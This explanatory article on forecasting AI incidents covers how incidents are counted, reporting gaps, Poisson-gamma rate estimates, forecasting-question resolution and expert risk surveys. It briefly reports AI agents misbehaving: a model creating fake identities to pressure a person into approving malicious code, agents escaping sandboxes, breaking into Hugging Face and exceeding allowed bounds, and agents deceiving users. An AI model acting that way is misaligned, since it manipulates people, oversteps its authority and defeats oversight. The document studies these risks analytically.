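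Anyone counting news stories could also easily record one incident as several. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology discussed a case of social engineering from AISI's testing, and AISI published its own report later that month. On 23 October, the Associated Press reported the fake identities as a new disclosure from Anthropic.

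The OECD's monitor has both overcounted and undercounted incidents. Its entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is for the Observatory's July count, so the monitor counted a news story about 300 incidents as another incident. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry dated 10 August, combines cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese AI company Moonshot in a single record.

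There are also strong reasons to think that monitoring misses most events. The Observatory counts a case only if a user notices it, recognises it as misbehaviour and posts evidence on X. Software developers posted most of this year's cases, but confidentiality rules prevent many other developers from sharing their screens. Concealed behaviour is the hardest to count, because a user whom an agent has deceived doesn't know there is anything to post.

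The AI Incident Database does not fill this gap. Atherton counted 148 additions to the database between May and July 2026, covering every kind of AI harm, while the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July alone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the database.

Companies have more information, but they also miss things. The Medicare case stayed out of public view for over three months, and it took a search of 141,000 runs to find Anthropic's first three incidents. Even the UK institute, which was testing for dangerous behaviour, had no system built to monitor its evaluation live, though it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July. Matias and Zhang point out that a developer that releases a model for others to run on their own computers may never learn what the model does there. Verma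 (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. These two companies alone were therefore investigating more than ten times as many incidents as the Observatory counted for the year. Many of the incidents may be trivial, and the companies could have found them by searching years of records using a very broad definition of an incident. Even so, the difference suggests that public counts miss far more cases than they duplicate. News coverage can therefore exaggerate the seriousness of a typical case even though most cases go unreported.

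### Which data would separate the explanations?

The most helpful comparisons would be to run the same test on older and newer models, and to search stored records of ordinary agent use from different months with the same detection software. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone accounts for the rise in reported cases.

| Explanation | Same test on old and new models | Same software on old and new records |
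|---|---|---|
| Agents became more likely to overstep | Newer models overstep more often | More cases per hour of use in newer records |
| People used agents more | No difference | More cases in newer records, but no more per hour |
| People looked harder | No difference | Just as many cases in older records, mostly unreported |

The first comparison needs many more runs than the UK institute's evaluation had. If the true rates were 4% for an older model and 8% for a newer one, the institute would need about 550 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to test with the developers' filters switched on, because results without them are weak evidence about ordinary use.

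Only the companies have the records needed to make the second comparison. They would need to publish how many hours their agents worked, how many unauthorised actions the software found, and the software's error rate. They should report tests separately from ordinary use, since a company that doubles its testing will find more incidents even if its customers have no more trouble than before.

For each case, companies should publish the dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure. Forecasters could then count cases by event date and allow the same reporting time for each month's cases, for example by comparing only those that became public within 90 days. A cut-off this short can leave out cases with serious delays, such as the Medicare case, which would just miss it.

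The Observatory could use data it already has to test whether publicity about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI announced on 21 July, caused the whole July increase. If it did, the count should have stayed near June's 5.3 a day until the announcement, then risen to about 18 a day for the rest of the month. A rise that began in early July would need another explanation.

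## How should a forecaster turn incident records into probabilities?

If a company published how many hours its agents worked and how many unauthorised actions it found, a forecaster could use the two numbers to estimate the chance of another such action next year. The calculation is simple, but deciding what to count and estimating how much was missed are harder, and mistakes in those steps usually make the estimate less accurate than arithmetic mistakes do.

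The forecaster first has to define the event precisely enough that two strangers would later agree on whether it happened. "How many times in 2027 will this company's agents delete a customer's files without permission?" is much better than "Will AI agents become more dangerous?", which is too vague, but it should also specify whether one command that deletes fifty customers' files counts as one event or fifty. The question format that Mengesha and colleagues use makes such gaps easier to spot.

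The forecaster next chooses a comparison class, the set of past cases similar enough to learn from. A broad class has more cases, but they resemble the event less. The class might include only this company's current agents, or every agent released since 2025. Trying both is useful because if the answers differ a lot, the forecast is less certain than it would appear from either calculation alone.

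The forecaster then estimates the exposure of that class, for example in hours of agent use, and divides the number of recorded events by it to get the recorded rate. This is the right rate for a question about the record itself, but for a question about harm, the forecaster must also divide by the reporting probability to get the occurrence rate.

A forecaster needs to project exposure and the rate separately, because they depend on different things. Sales figures help with exposure, and safety tests help with the rate. A trend line through the raw counts combines changes in exposure, the rate and reporting. Finally, the forecaster needs to widen the range, because next year's agents will differ from the ones in the record.

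### Three events in 2 million hours

Suppose a record contains three separate cases of agents deleting files without permission over 2 million hours of use (invented numbers). The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a steady average rate. If a period averages m events, the chance of seeing none is e^−m, where e is about 2.718. When m is 1, that chance is about 37%.

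The forecaster doesn't know the rate, only that some rates fit the record better than others. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to express this, because its two parameters work like earlier data, the first like a number of events and the second like an amount of exposure. A forecaster who starts with Gamma(a, b) and then observes n events in exposure E ends up with Gamma(a + n, b + E). The average of that distribution is the estimate:

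**estimated rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + E)**

Forecasters who know very little often use Gamma(0.5, 0) as the starting distribution, or prior. This is equivalent to half an event in zero hours. It has little influence once there are several events, but it keeps the estimate above zero if there are none. Here the result is Gamma(3.5, 2), which gives an estimate of 3.5 ÷ 2 = 1.75 recorded events per million hours. Under the model, there is a 90% chance that the recorded rate is between 0.54 and 3.5.

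The comparison class can matter more than that interval. If the forecaster added an older agent with one recorded event in 6 million hours, the estimate would drop to 4.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 per million hours. The forecaster has to judge whether the older agent belongs in the class, based on whether it had the same access to people's files.

So far the estimate covers only recorded events. The table shows the rate of all events, recorded or not, for several reporting probabilities.

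| Reporting probability | Estimated true rate per million hours | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75 | 0.54 to 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1.1 to 7 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 5.4 to 35 |
| 2% | 87.5 | 27 to 176 |

If the reporting probability could be anything from 2% to 50%, the true rate could be anything from about 1 to 176. This range is wider than a 90% interval because each end combines an unlucky sample with the most extreme reporting probability. If each doubling of the reporting probability is equally likely, the 90% interval is about 2.6 to 86, with a middle value of 15.

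Chance alone makes the top of the range 6.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about the reporting probability multiplies that ratio by another 25, so the forecaster should reduce that uncertainty first. Ten times as much data (30 events in 20 million hours), with the same uncertainty about reporting, would still leave a range of about 2.2 to 100 events per million hours. An audit that narrowed the reporting probability to between 5% and 20% would help more, leaving a range of about 2.7 to 70 even with only the original three events.

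### From a rate to a forecast

The chance of at least one event follows from the chance of none:

**chance of at least one = 1 − e^−(rate × exposure)**

A company that plans to use these agents for 100,000 hours next year should expect 0.175 recorded events at a rate of 1.75 per million hours, which gives about a 16% chance of at least one. That forecast is reasonably reliable if the company's cases are as likely to be recorded as other people's. The chance that an agent deletes any files, recorded or not, is about 10% if the true rate is 1 per million hours, 78% if it is 15, and almost 100% if it is 176.

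Forecasting a total works similarly. If total use rises from 2 million hours to 6 million, and neither the rate nor the reporting probability changes, the expected number of recorded events is 1.75 × 6 = 10.5. A Poisson distribution with that mean gives a 90% range of 5 to 16. But the rate is estimated from only three events, and allowing for this uncertainty widens the range to between 2 and 23. A forecaster who is unsure about usage should repeat the calculation with low and high figures. With 4 million hours the expected number is 7, and with 9 million it is about 16.

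Even that range holds only if the agents stay the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers' usual models will always lag behind AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. Loss data therefore go out of date quickly.

A forecaster can allow for this by giving old data less weight. If each past event and each past hour counts as half, three events in 2 million hours become 1.5 events in 1 million. The estimate rises slightly to 2 per million hours, because the half event in the prior now matters more, and the 90% interval widens to between 0.36 and 4.7. The choice of one half is a judgment, but it is better than assuming that next year's agents will be the same as last year's.

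Test results can help with that judgment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers use performance tests to set prices, much as they use past losses. If a new agent deletes files twice as often as the old one in the same test, a forecaster has a reason to raise the estimated incident rate. The actual rate may not double in ordinary use, because customers set different tasks and restrict their agents differently.

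#### Faults that cause several events

The Poisson model assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely, but a single fault can affect many users at once. Suppose a forecaster expects ten events next year. If the events are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. If they come from independent faults that each cause five events, with two faults expected, the chance of none is e^−2, or about 14%. Clustering leaves the expected total at ten but makes years with very few or very many events far more likely.

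Clustering also means the record contains less information than it seems to. If all three file deletions came from one faulty update, the forecaster has seen only one fault in 2 million hours. The estimate is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 faults per million hours, and the chance that the firm with 100,000 hours records at least one falls from 16% to about 7%. The break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models raise the same issue because they involved the same test-environment fault.

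When many firms rely on the same supplier, one fault can cause them all to fail at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one firm has one. If the firms all use the same model and can only fail together, that chance falls to 1%, but an insurer covering them all would have to pay 100 claims in the same week. To forecast the chance of a very bad year, a forecaster should count shared faults and estimate how many users each one could affect.

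### When a question resolves on a database count

Someone resolves a forecasting question by checking a named source. If that source is an incident database, the answer depends on reporters, editors and software as well as on the harm that occurred.

In February 2026, Good Judgment Open asked the public to forecast how many healthcare entries the OECD's monitor would show for February to May (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The monitor had shown 59 entries for those months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the question's first day, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total of 105 to 134 and a 2% chance to 165 or more.

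Extrapolating the trend and assuming no growth both give forecasts very different from the crowd's. Another year of 75% growth would have produced about 180 entries. With no growth, the Poisson-gamma model gives about a 50% chance of 75 to 104 entries, but the crowd gave that range only 7%. The crowd therefore expected moderate growth, perhaps in harm but perhaps only in news about hospital software. The monitor's change of method in November 2024 could account for part of the jump from 59 to 103 entries, so understanding the OECD's classifier might have helped a forecaster more than medical knowledge.

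The date someone checks the count matters too, because the AI Incident Database keeps revising past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. Suppose a question is whether the database will have more incidents for 2026 than for 2025, and a judge looks up both totals in January 2027. The 2025 total will have had an extra year to collect late additions, so the comparison favours "no". It would be fairer to compare the 2026 total in January 2027 with the 2025 total as it stood in January 2026.

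#### Questions that depend on attribution

Some forecasting questions don't require counting incidents, but their answers depend on what investigators and journalists conclude. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people forecast whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. Their final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved "no".

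The damage requirement was fairly low, since a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could meet it, and AI-written phishing emails counted as use of AI. But an established organisation had to link the attack to a state-backed group, and credible reporting had to support the resolution. To use invented figures, someone who thought there was a 40% chance of such an attack, and a 10% chance that investigators would establish all this in time if it happened, would also have arrived at 4%. The "no" is therefore weak evidence that no such attack occurred. The rules could also have produced a false "yes", because a credible report that called an attack "AI-powered" was enough to establish the role of AI.

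Two older questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar problems. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required people to "widely" attribute the disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) required an attack to use a large language model "in some important way". The final forecasts were 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively, and both questions resolved "no". Forecasters had to predict how a judge would read "widely" and "important" as well as what attackers would do.

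When a forecasting question sets a deadline for public documentation, an incident can happen before the deadline and still not count. *Will there be an AI loss of control*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, concerns damages of at least $100 million and requires public documentation of the incident by 31 December 2026. If the median delay of 117 days that Allmendinger and colleagues found applied here, an incident that began after early September would have less than an even chance of being documented in time. A $100 million loss would probably become public faster, but an incident late in the year could still be documented too late to count.

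### Similar disasters, very different odds

Forecasts of larger AI disasters vary widely, and differences in wording explain only some of the variation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 70%, and members of the public gave a median of 35%.

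Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% to 18% by then. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, forecasters gave a 75% chance of an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by nearly the same deadline.

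The damage threshold is a hundred times lower on Metaculus, so the two forecasts could be consistent if most of the 75% came from expensive accidents that kill few people. But Metaculus forecasters also gave a 40% probability to an AI malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. Nearly any event that met this threshold would also meet the Forecasting Research Institute's, so the Metaculus probability should be lower, but it is more than twice as high. The groups made their forecasts at different times, but they seem to disagree about the risk itself, and a forecaster should find out why before averaging their numbers.

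Small changes in what a question counts can also affect its probability more than large changes in severity. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares betting markets and finds a higher probability for a disaster with a threshold of 1,000,000 deaths than for one with a threshold of 100,000. It attributes this mostly to differences in the markets' rules, since forecasters may think malicious use or economic damage is more likely than direct mass killing. The market with the higher death threshold could also resolve "yes" if the disaster caused $100 billion in damage.

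Thinly traded markets can be inconsistent even within one question. Bettors on another Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, put the chance of an incident at 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. Those prices imply a 4% chance in 2029 if no incident has happened by then, and a 36% chance in 2030 if there has still been none. Such a jump is hard to explain, so a forecaster would do better to draw a smooth curve through the prices than to trust any single year.

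The same question may require a judge to make many decisions. Its rules count each death as $10 million, exclude ordinary software bugs, and require an AI that is "sufficiently advanced". A deepfake campaign counts if AI largely runs it but not if people merely use AI as a tool, and anything in between cancels the bets. A forecaster who disagrees with the market price should check whether the disagreement is about AI or about these rules.

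### Better sources for settling questions

The best source for settling a forecasting question is a record that an organization has to keep for its own reasons, under rules that don't change during the forecast period. US self-driving crash reports come closest to this, but their reporting rules have changed. A question about them should therefore count only crashes that had to be reported under both the old and new rules. If it concerns a crash rate, it should also specify which mileage estimate to use.

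Forecasters can also use official loss figures. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the forecast for rapid progress implies growth of about 22% a year, slower than the 27% or so a year from 2022 to 2025. Resolving this question doesn't require determining whether a scammer used AI, but the total depends on how many victims report their losses, and it won't show how much of any increase AI caused.

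Better sources may appear before some long-term questions resolve. On Metaculus, 37 forecasters put the chance that the US government will maintain a public list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030 at 58.5% (*Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents*, 2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, an anonymous voluntary reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, and a shared database that includes insurers' private claims. Claims would be especially useful for forecasting financial harm, because firms have to report a loss to be compensated for it. They would still leave out uninsured victims.

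Until then, question writers can require judges to count distinct events, exclude general articles and save a copy of the database on the closing date. They can also set one deadline for the event and a later one for its documentation, perhaps six months afterwards. For important harms, it helps to ask one question about the database's count and another about an independent estimate of occurrences from a survey or audit. If the count rises and the independent estimate doesn't, the most likely explanation is better reporting.

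### How to update on a case that is all over the news

Suppose the agents in the example work another 500,000 hours, during which one more of them deletes a customer's files, and forty news outlets cover the case. The record now contains four events in 2.5 million hours, so the estimate rises from 1.75 to 4.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.8 per million hours. The change is small because the earlier estimate already implied about 0.9 recorded events in 500,000 hours.

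Counting each story as an event would raise the estimate to 43.5 ÷ 2.5 = 17.4. It is easy to make a similar mistake informally while reading the news. Someone who raises the odds of another case by just 10% after each of forty stories will multiply them by about 45. The stories aren't independent evidence, since all forty are about the same deleted files.

Another mistake is to add the event but forget the hours in which nothing happened. This gives 4.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25, which is 25% too high. Forecasters who revise their numbers only after bad news make this mistake repeatedly. If the extra 500,000 hours had passed without a recorded event, the estimate should have fallen to 1.4, even though newspapers would not have reported those uneventful hours.

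A workable rule for a single famous case is to add one event and all the exposure since the last update, and to change nothing else unless the case reveals something new about how the harm happens. The update can still be large if there were few cases before. If this had been the first recorded case, the rule would have raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.6.

A case reveals something new if, for example, the agent also deleted the backups, using a password nobody knew it could access. The forecaster should then check which other agents have similar access and adjust the rate once, writing down the reason. Later stories justify another change only if they contain new facts, such as an investigation's finding that there were ten more victims or that an employee deleted the files.

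The forecaster should also expect more reports for a while, because customers who have read about the case will check their own files. Three more cases recorded the following month could be old deletions that nobody had noticed. The forecaster can reduce the risk of mistaking them for a surge by dating each case to when it happened and assuming a higher reporting probability for the months after the story.

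### Why is calibration on rare events hard to check?

Forecasters usually judge their record with a scoring rule, most commonly the Brier score, which *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* describes as the mean squared error of the forecasts. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

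The version of the log score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.105 if the event doesn't occur and 2.3 if it does. A forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event occurs.

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. But the rules penalize mistakes about rare events very differently. The table shows the scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1%.

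| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.00100 | 0.00108 |
| Log score if it doesn't happen | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Log score if it happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Expected log score | 0.0079 | 0.0146 |

If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high, but it adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, or 8% of a perfect forecaster's score. Nobody would notice that difference on a list of ordinary questions. The same error adds about 0.0067 to the expected log score, or 85% of the perfect forecaster's score. The log score also penalizes underestimates more heavily. If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the expected log penalty is about 0.014, twice as large as for the opposite mistake, while the Brier penalty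 is the same in both directions.

The log score penalises the mistake more heavily, but it can't make up for a lack of events. The forecasts for the three cyberattack questions above were 0.5%, 0.4% and 4%, and all three resolved "no". Someone who had answered 5% to each would also have expected three "no" answers most of the time. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the lower forecasts by only 1.11 to 1. The questions are not even fully independent, since they all concern AI-enabled cyberattacks.

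A "yes" can be much more informative than a "no". In an earlier tournament, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave 9%. The outcome will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't, but the experts by 9 to 1 if he does. People who give very low probabilities can therefore look slightly better than their rivals for years and then lose that lead on one question.

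Rejecting a 1% forecast as too high at the usual 5% significance level takes about 300 independent questions that all resolve "no", far more than exist about AI disasters. Forecasters can learn more quickly from more common events that involve the same reasoning, such as agent failures that cost $10,000 instead of $1 billion. They can also give 90% intervals for the counts of many separate harms. If only 12 of 20 independent counts fall inside their intervals, the forecaster is almost certainly overconfident, since well-calibrated intervals would produce a result that bad less than once in 2,000 tries. Poor forecasts of small failures are a good reason to distrust a forecaster's other numbers, although accurate ones don't prove that the forecaster can predict large failures.

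## What do incident records say about a disaster that has not happened yet?

Small AI failures are common enough to count, but the worst AI disasters people discuss have never happened. No AI system has killed a million people, for example, so anyone estimating the probability of such an event has to start from a count of zero. That count is some evidence about the probability, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

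### How much does a clean record rule out?

Suppose a kind of disaster happens at an average rate of r a year, and n years pass without one. Under the Poisson model, the chance of such a clean record is e^−rn. The higher the rate, the luckier the clean record, so a forecaster can ask what rate would make it a 1-in-20 fluke. That is the rate for which e^−rn = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so rn must be 3:

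**95% upper bound on the rate = 3 ÷ exposure without an event**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of 300 patients has had a particular side effect, as many as 1 in 100 patients could still get it.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by late 2026 the world had gone about four years with widely used chatbots and no AI catastrophe. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 catastrophes a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one in any given year. The record therefore rules out only rates that would make a catastrophe more likely than not each year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

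The bound is not an estimate, so it gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. The Poisson-gamma model does give an estimate, but with no events it depends almost entirely on the prior. A prior worth half an event gives an 11% chance of a catastrophe in the fifth year, while a prior worth a tenth of an event gives 2%. The clean record also does little to settle disagreements about the risk. Four clean years would have a probability of about 66% if the risk were 10% a year and would be almost certain if it were 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1.

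All this assumes that the four years were alike, but people used AI far more in the fourth year than in the first. Suppose use doubled every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. The four years then contain 15 units of use without a catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 catastrophes per unit. If use doubles again to 16 units, the bound for the fifth year is 3.2 catastrophes, more than four times the figure that ignored growth. When use grows this fast, next year's exposure is larger than all past exposure combined, so past years are weak evidence about next year. AI systems are also becoming more capable, which this example leaves out.

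### Would anyone be around to see the worst case?

If AI had already killed everyone, nobody would be left to read the incident records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that survivors will therefore underestimate the risk of events that tend to leave no survivors, an effect they call the anthropic shadow.

Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe in some period, and one in ten of the planets struck keeps any inhabitants. If catastrophe strikes 500 planets, 550 will still be inhabited afterward, made up of the 500 that escaped and 50 that were struck. Only those 50, or 9% of the planets still inhabited, will have a catastrophe in their history, even though the true chance was 50%. If no planet that was struck ever kept any inhabitants, every surviving planet would have no catastrophe in its history, however likely catastrophes were.

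One objection to the anthropic shadow is that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie, writing about a different question, imagined a man who survives a firing squad because every shot misses. The man could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that has survived should think it somewhat more likely that the danger was small. Defenders of the shadow can reply that if there are many civilisations, some will survive even when the danger is great, and only those will be around to ask how great it was. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right.

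The dispute makes little difference for AI. The shadow affects only disasters that kill a large share of the people who would otherwise observe them. A disaster with a million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of the world's population alive, so its absence from the record counts as evidence in the usual way. For extinction, four years of survival would be weak evidence even under the firing-squad reasoning, with a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, so a forecaster who accepts the shadow gives up little reassurance. The shadow also gives no reason to think the risk is high, because under it a clean record doesn't favor any rate over another.

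### Do small incidents predict large ones?

The record has no disasters, but it has thousands of smaller incidents. It may be a mistake to treat these as the base of a pyramid with disasters at the top. The pyramid idea comes from workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers came to call this the accident triangle, and many took it to mean that preventing enough minor injuries would also prevent deaths.

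Critics point out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records have not survived. More fundamentally, they argue that a ratio between small and large accidents doesn't show that both have the same causes. If they don't, preventing the small ones may do nothing about the large ones. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the crew was marking seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people. The low injury rate reflected how well the crew avoided accidents such as slips and falls, but it had no bearing on whether the well was sealed.

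The triangle works better when luck alone decides how bad an event is. A self-driving car that fails to notice pedestrians will bruise some and kill others, depending mostly on its speed, so the minor collisions are good evidence about the fatal ones. But a chatbot inventing a refund policy and an agent attacking a power grid are different kinds of event, so three hundred invented policies don't make the attack any more likely.

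#### The arithmetic of very large losses

Even when small and large events share a cause, it is hard to estimate how often large ones will happen from records of small ones. Many kinds of loss have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Deaths in wars and earthquakes roughly follow this pattern. A simple model is the Pareto distribution, in which the number of events larger than some size is proportional to that size raised to the power −α. If α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

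Suppose AI failures cause 100 losses a year (an invented figure) of at least $1 million each, and a forecaster wants to know how often to expect a loss of at least $1 billion.

| α | Expected losses of $1 billion or more per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 15 months |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.003 | 300 years |

The forecaster has to estimate α from the smaller losses. With 100 of them and a true value of 1, the estimate would usually fall between 0.8 and 1.2, which implies anything from one billion-dollar loss every two and a half years to one every 40 years. This range assumes complete records, and the records of AI losses are far from complete. It also assumes that the pattern continues unchanged up to sizes nobody has observed. The pattern could break if a new kind of failure appears, or if the company taking the loss has only $200 million to lose.

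#### A trillion conversations and fifty updates

Plentiful data may be nearly useless for predicting a disaster, and records of minor chatbot errors are an extreme case. A company might record a million wrong answers a day and know its error rate to several decimal places, but independent errors like these never add up to a sudden catastrophe. A sudden catastrophe would require a shared fault, such as an update that makes the model give the same harmful advice to 500 million people, or a hidden flaw that lets one attacker take over every copy.

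For such a fault, the relevant exposure is the number of updates. Suppose the company has released 50 updates, and its chatbot has held a trillion conversations without a shared disaster. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a trillion per conversation, but 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, per update. More conversations won't lower the per-update bound.

#### When a near miss is worth a thousand minor errors

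Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to study, so they learn from events that harmed nobody. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined faults at power plants and estimated the probability that each would have led to reactor core damage. It calls an event a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. Most faults fall below the lower threshold, and a few account for most of the risk.

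The same approach might work for an AI system that orders drugs in a hospital. In one year, the system might order 30 overdoses that would be fatal if given, and pharmacists might catch them all. If pharmacists catch 99% of such orders, each order carried a 1% chance of a death, so the expected number of deaths was 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. The incident record would show no deaths that year, and from that alone the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 expected deaths. Even 10,000 spelling mistakes by the same system would not have added to the risk.

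The 99% is the weak point. If the pharmacists start using the same AI system to check its own orders, the safeguard will no longer be independent of the fault, and the real figure could be much lower. The nuclear calculation works as well as it does because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail and have mapped how their failures combine. Nobody has comparable numbers for the filters, monitors and test environments meant to contain AI agents. A forecaster could call the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 a precursor of something worse, but couldn't estimate how likely the worse outcome was.

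A near miss is very informative if it shows that a safeguard people rely on doesn't work. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wrote a memo warning that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power, but it didn't reach other plants in time. In March 1979, the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted about half of the core. People could have learned most of what they needed to know from the one harmless event at Davis-Besse, but not from years of minor leaks and broken gauges.

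The importance of an AI incident depends on what stopped it from becoming worse. An incident is probably unimportant if several safeguards were still in place, but it deserves far more weight than its damage alone would justify if only luck prevented greater harm, such as when an attacker lost interest.

### What experts and the public expect

No one has yet done a precursor analysis for AI, so most published probabilities of catastrophe come from asking people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey to date. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the next five years. They rated severity only for the risks they knew well.

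The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The estimates were highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

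There are several reasons to be careful with these alarming numbers. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They are also averages, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is almost 11%. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors in experts' numerical forecasts seem to have very heavy tails. If so, averaging more experts' forecasts may not bring the result closer to the truth.

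The answer format may also have raised the numbers. According to MIT FutureTech, which hosts an online version of the results, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have given 20% to catastrophe, very close to the highest averages in the survey. This doesn't show that anyone answered that way, but asking only "How likely is a catastrophe?" might have produced lower answers, and that would be easy to test.

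Salience seems to affect experts too. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI ranked 8th out of 24, although the specialists had ranked it 20th for severity. One explanation they offer is that people gave more weight to prominent risks outside their own field.

#### Other panels, other numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. The institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. The table compares estimates from the survey and the tournament. The tournament figures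 come from a summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey (average) | Catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% | – |
| 2026 survey, slow progress (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% | – |
| 2026 survey, rapid progress (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% | – |
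| 2022 tournament (median) | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

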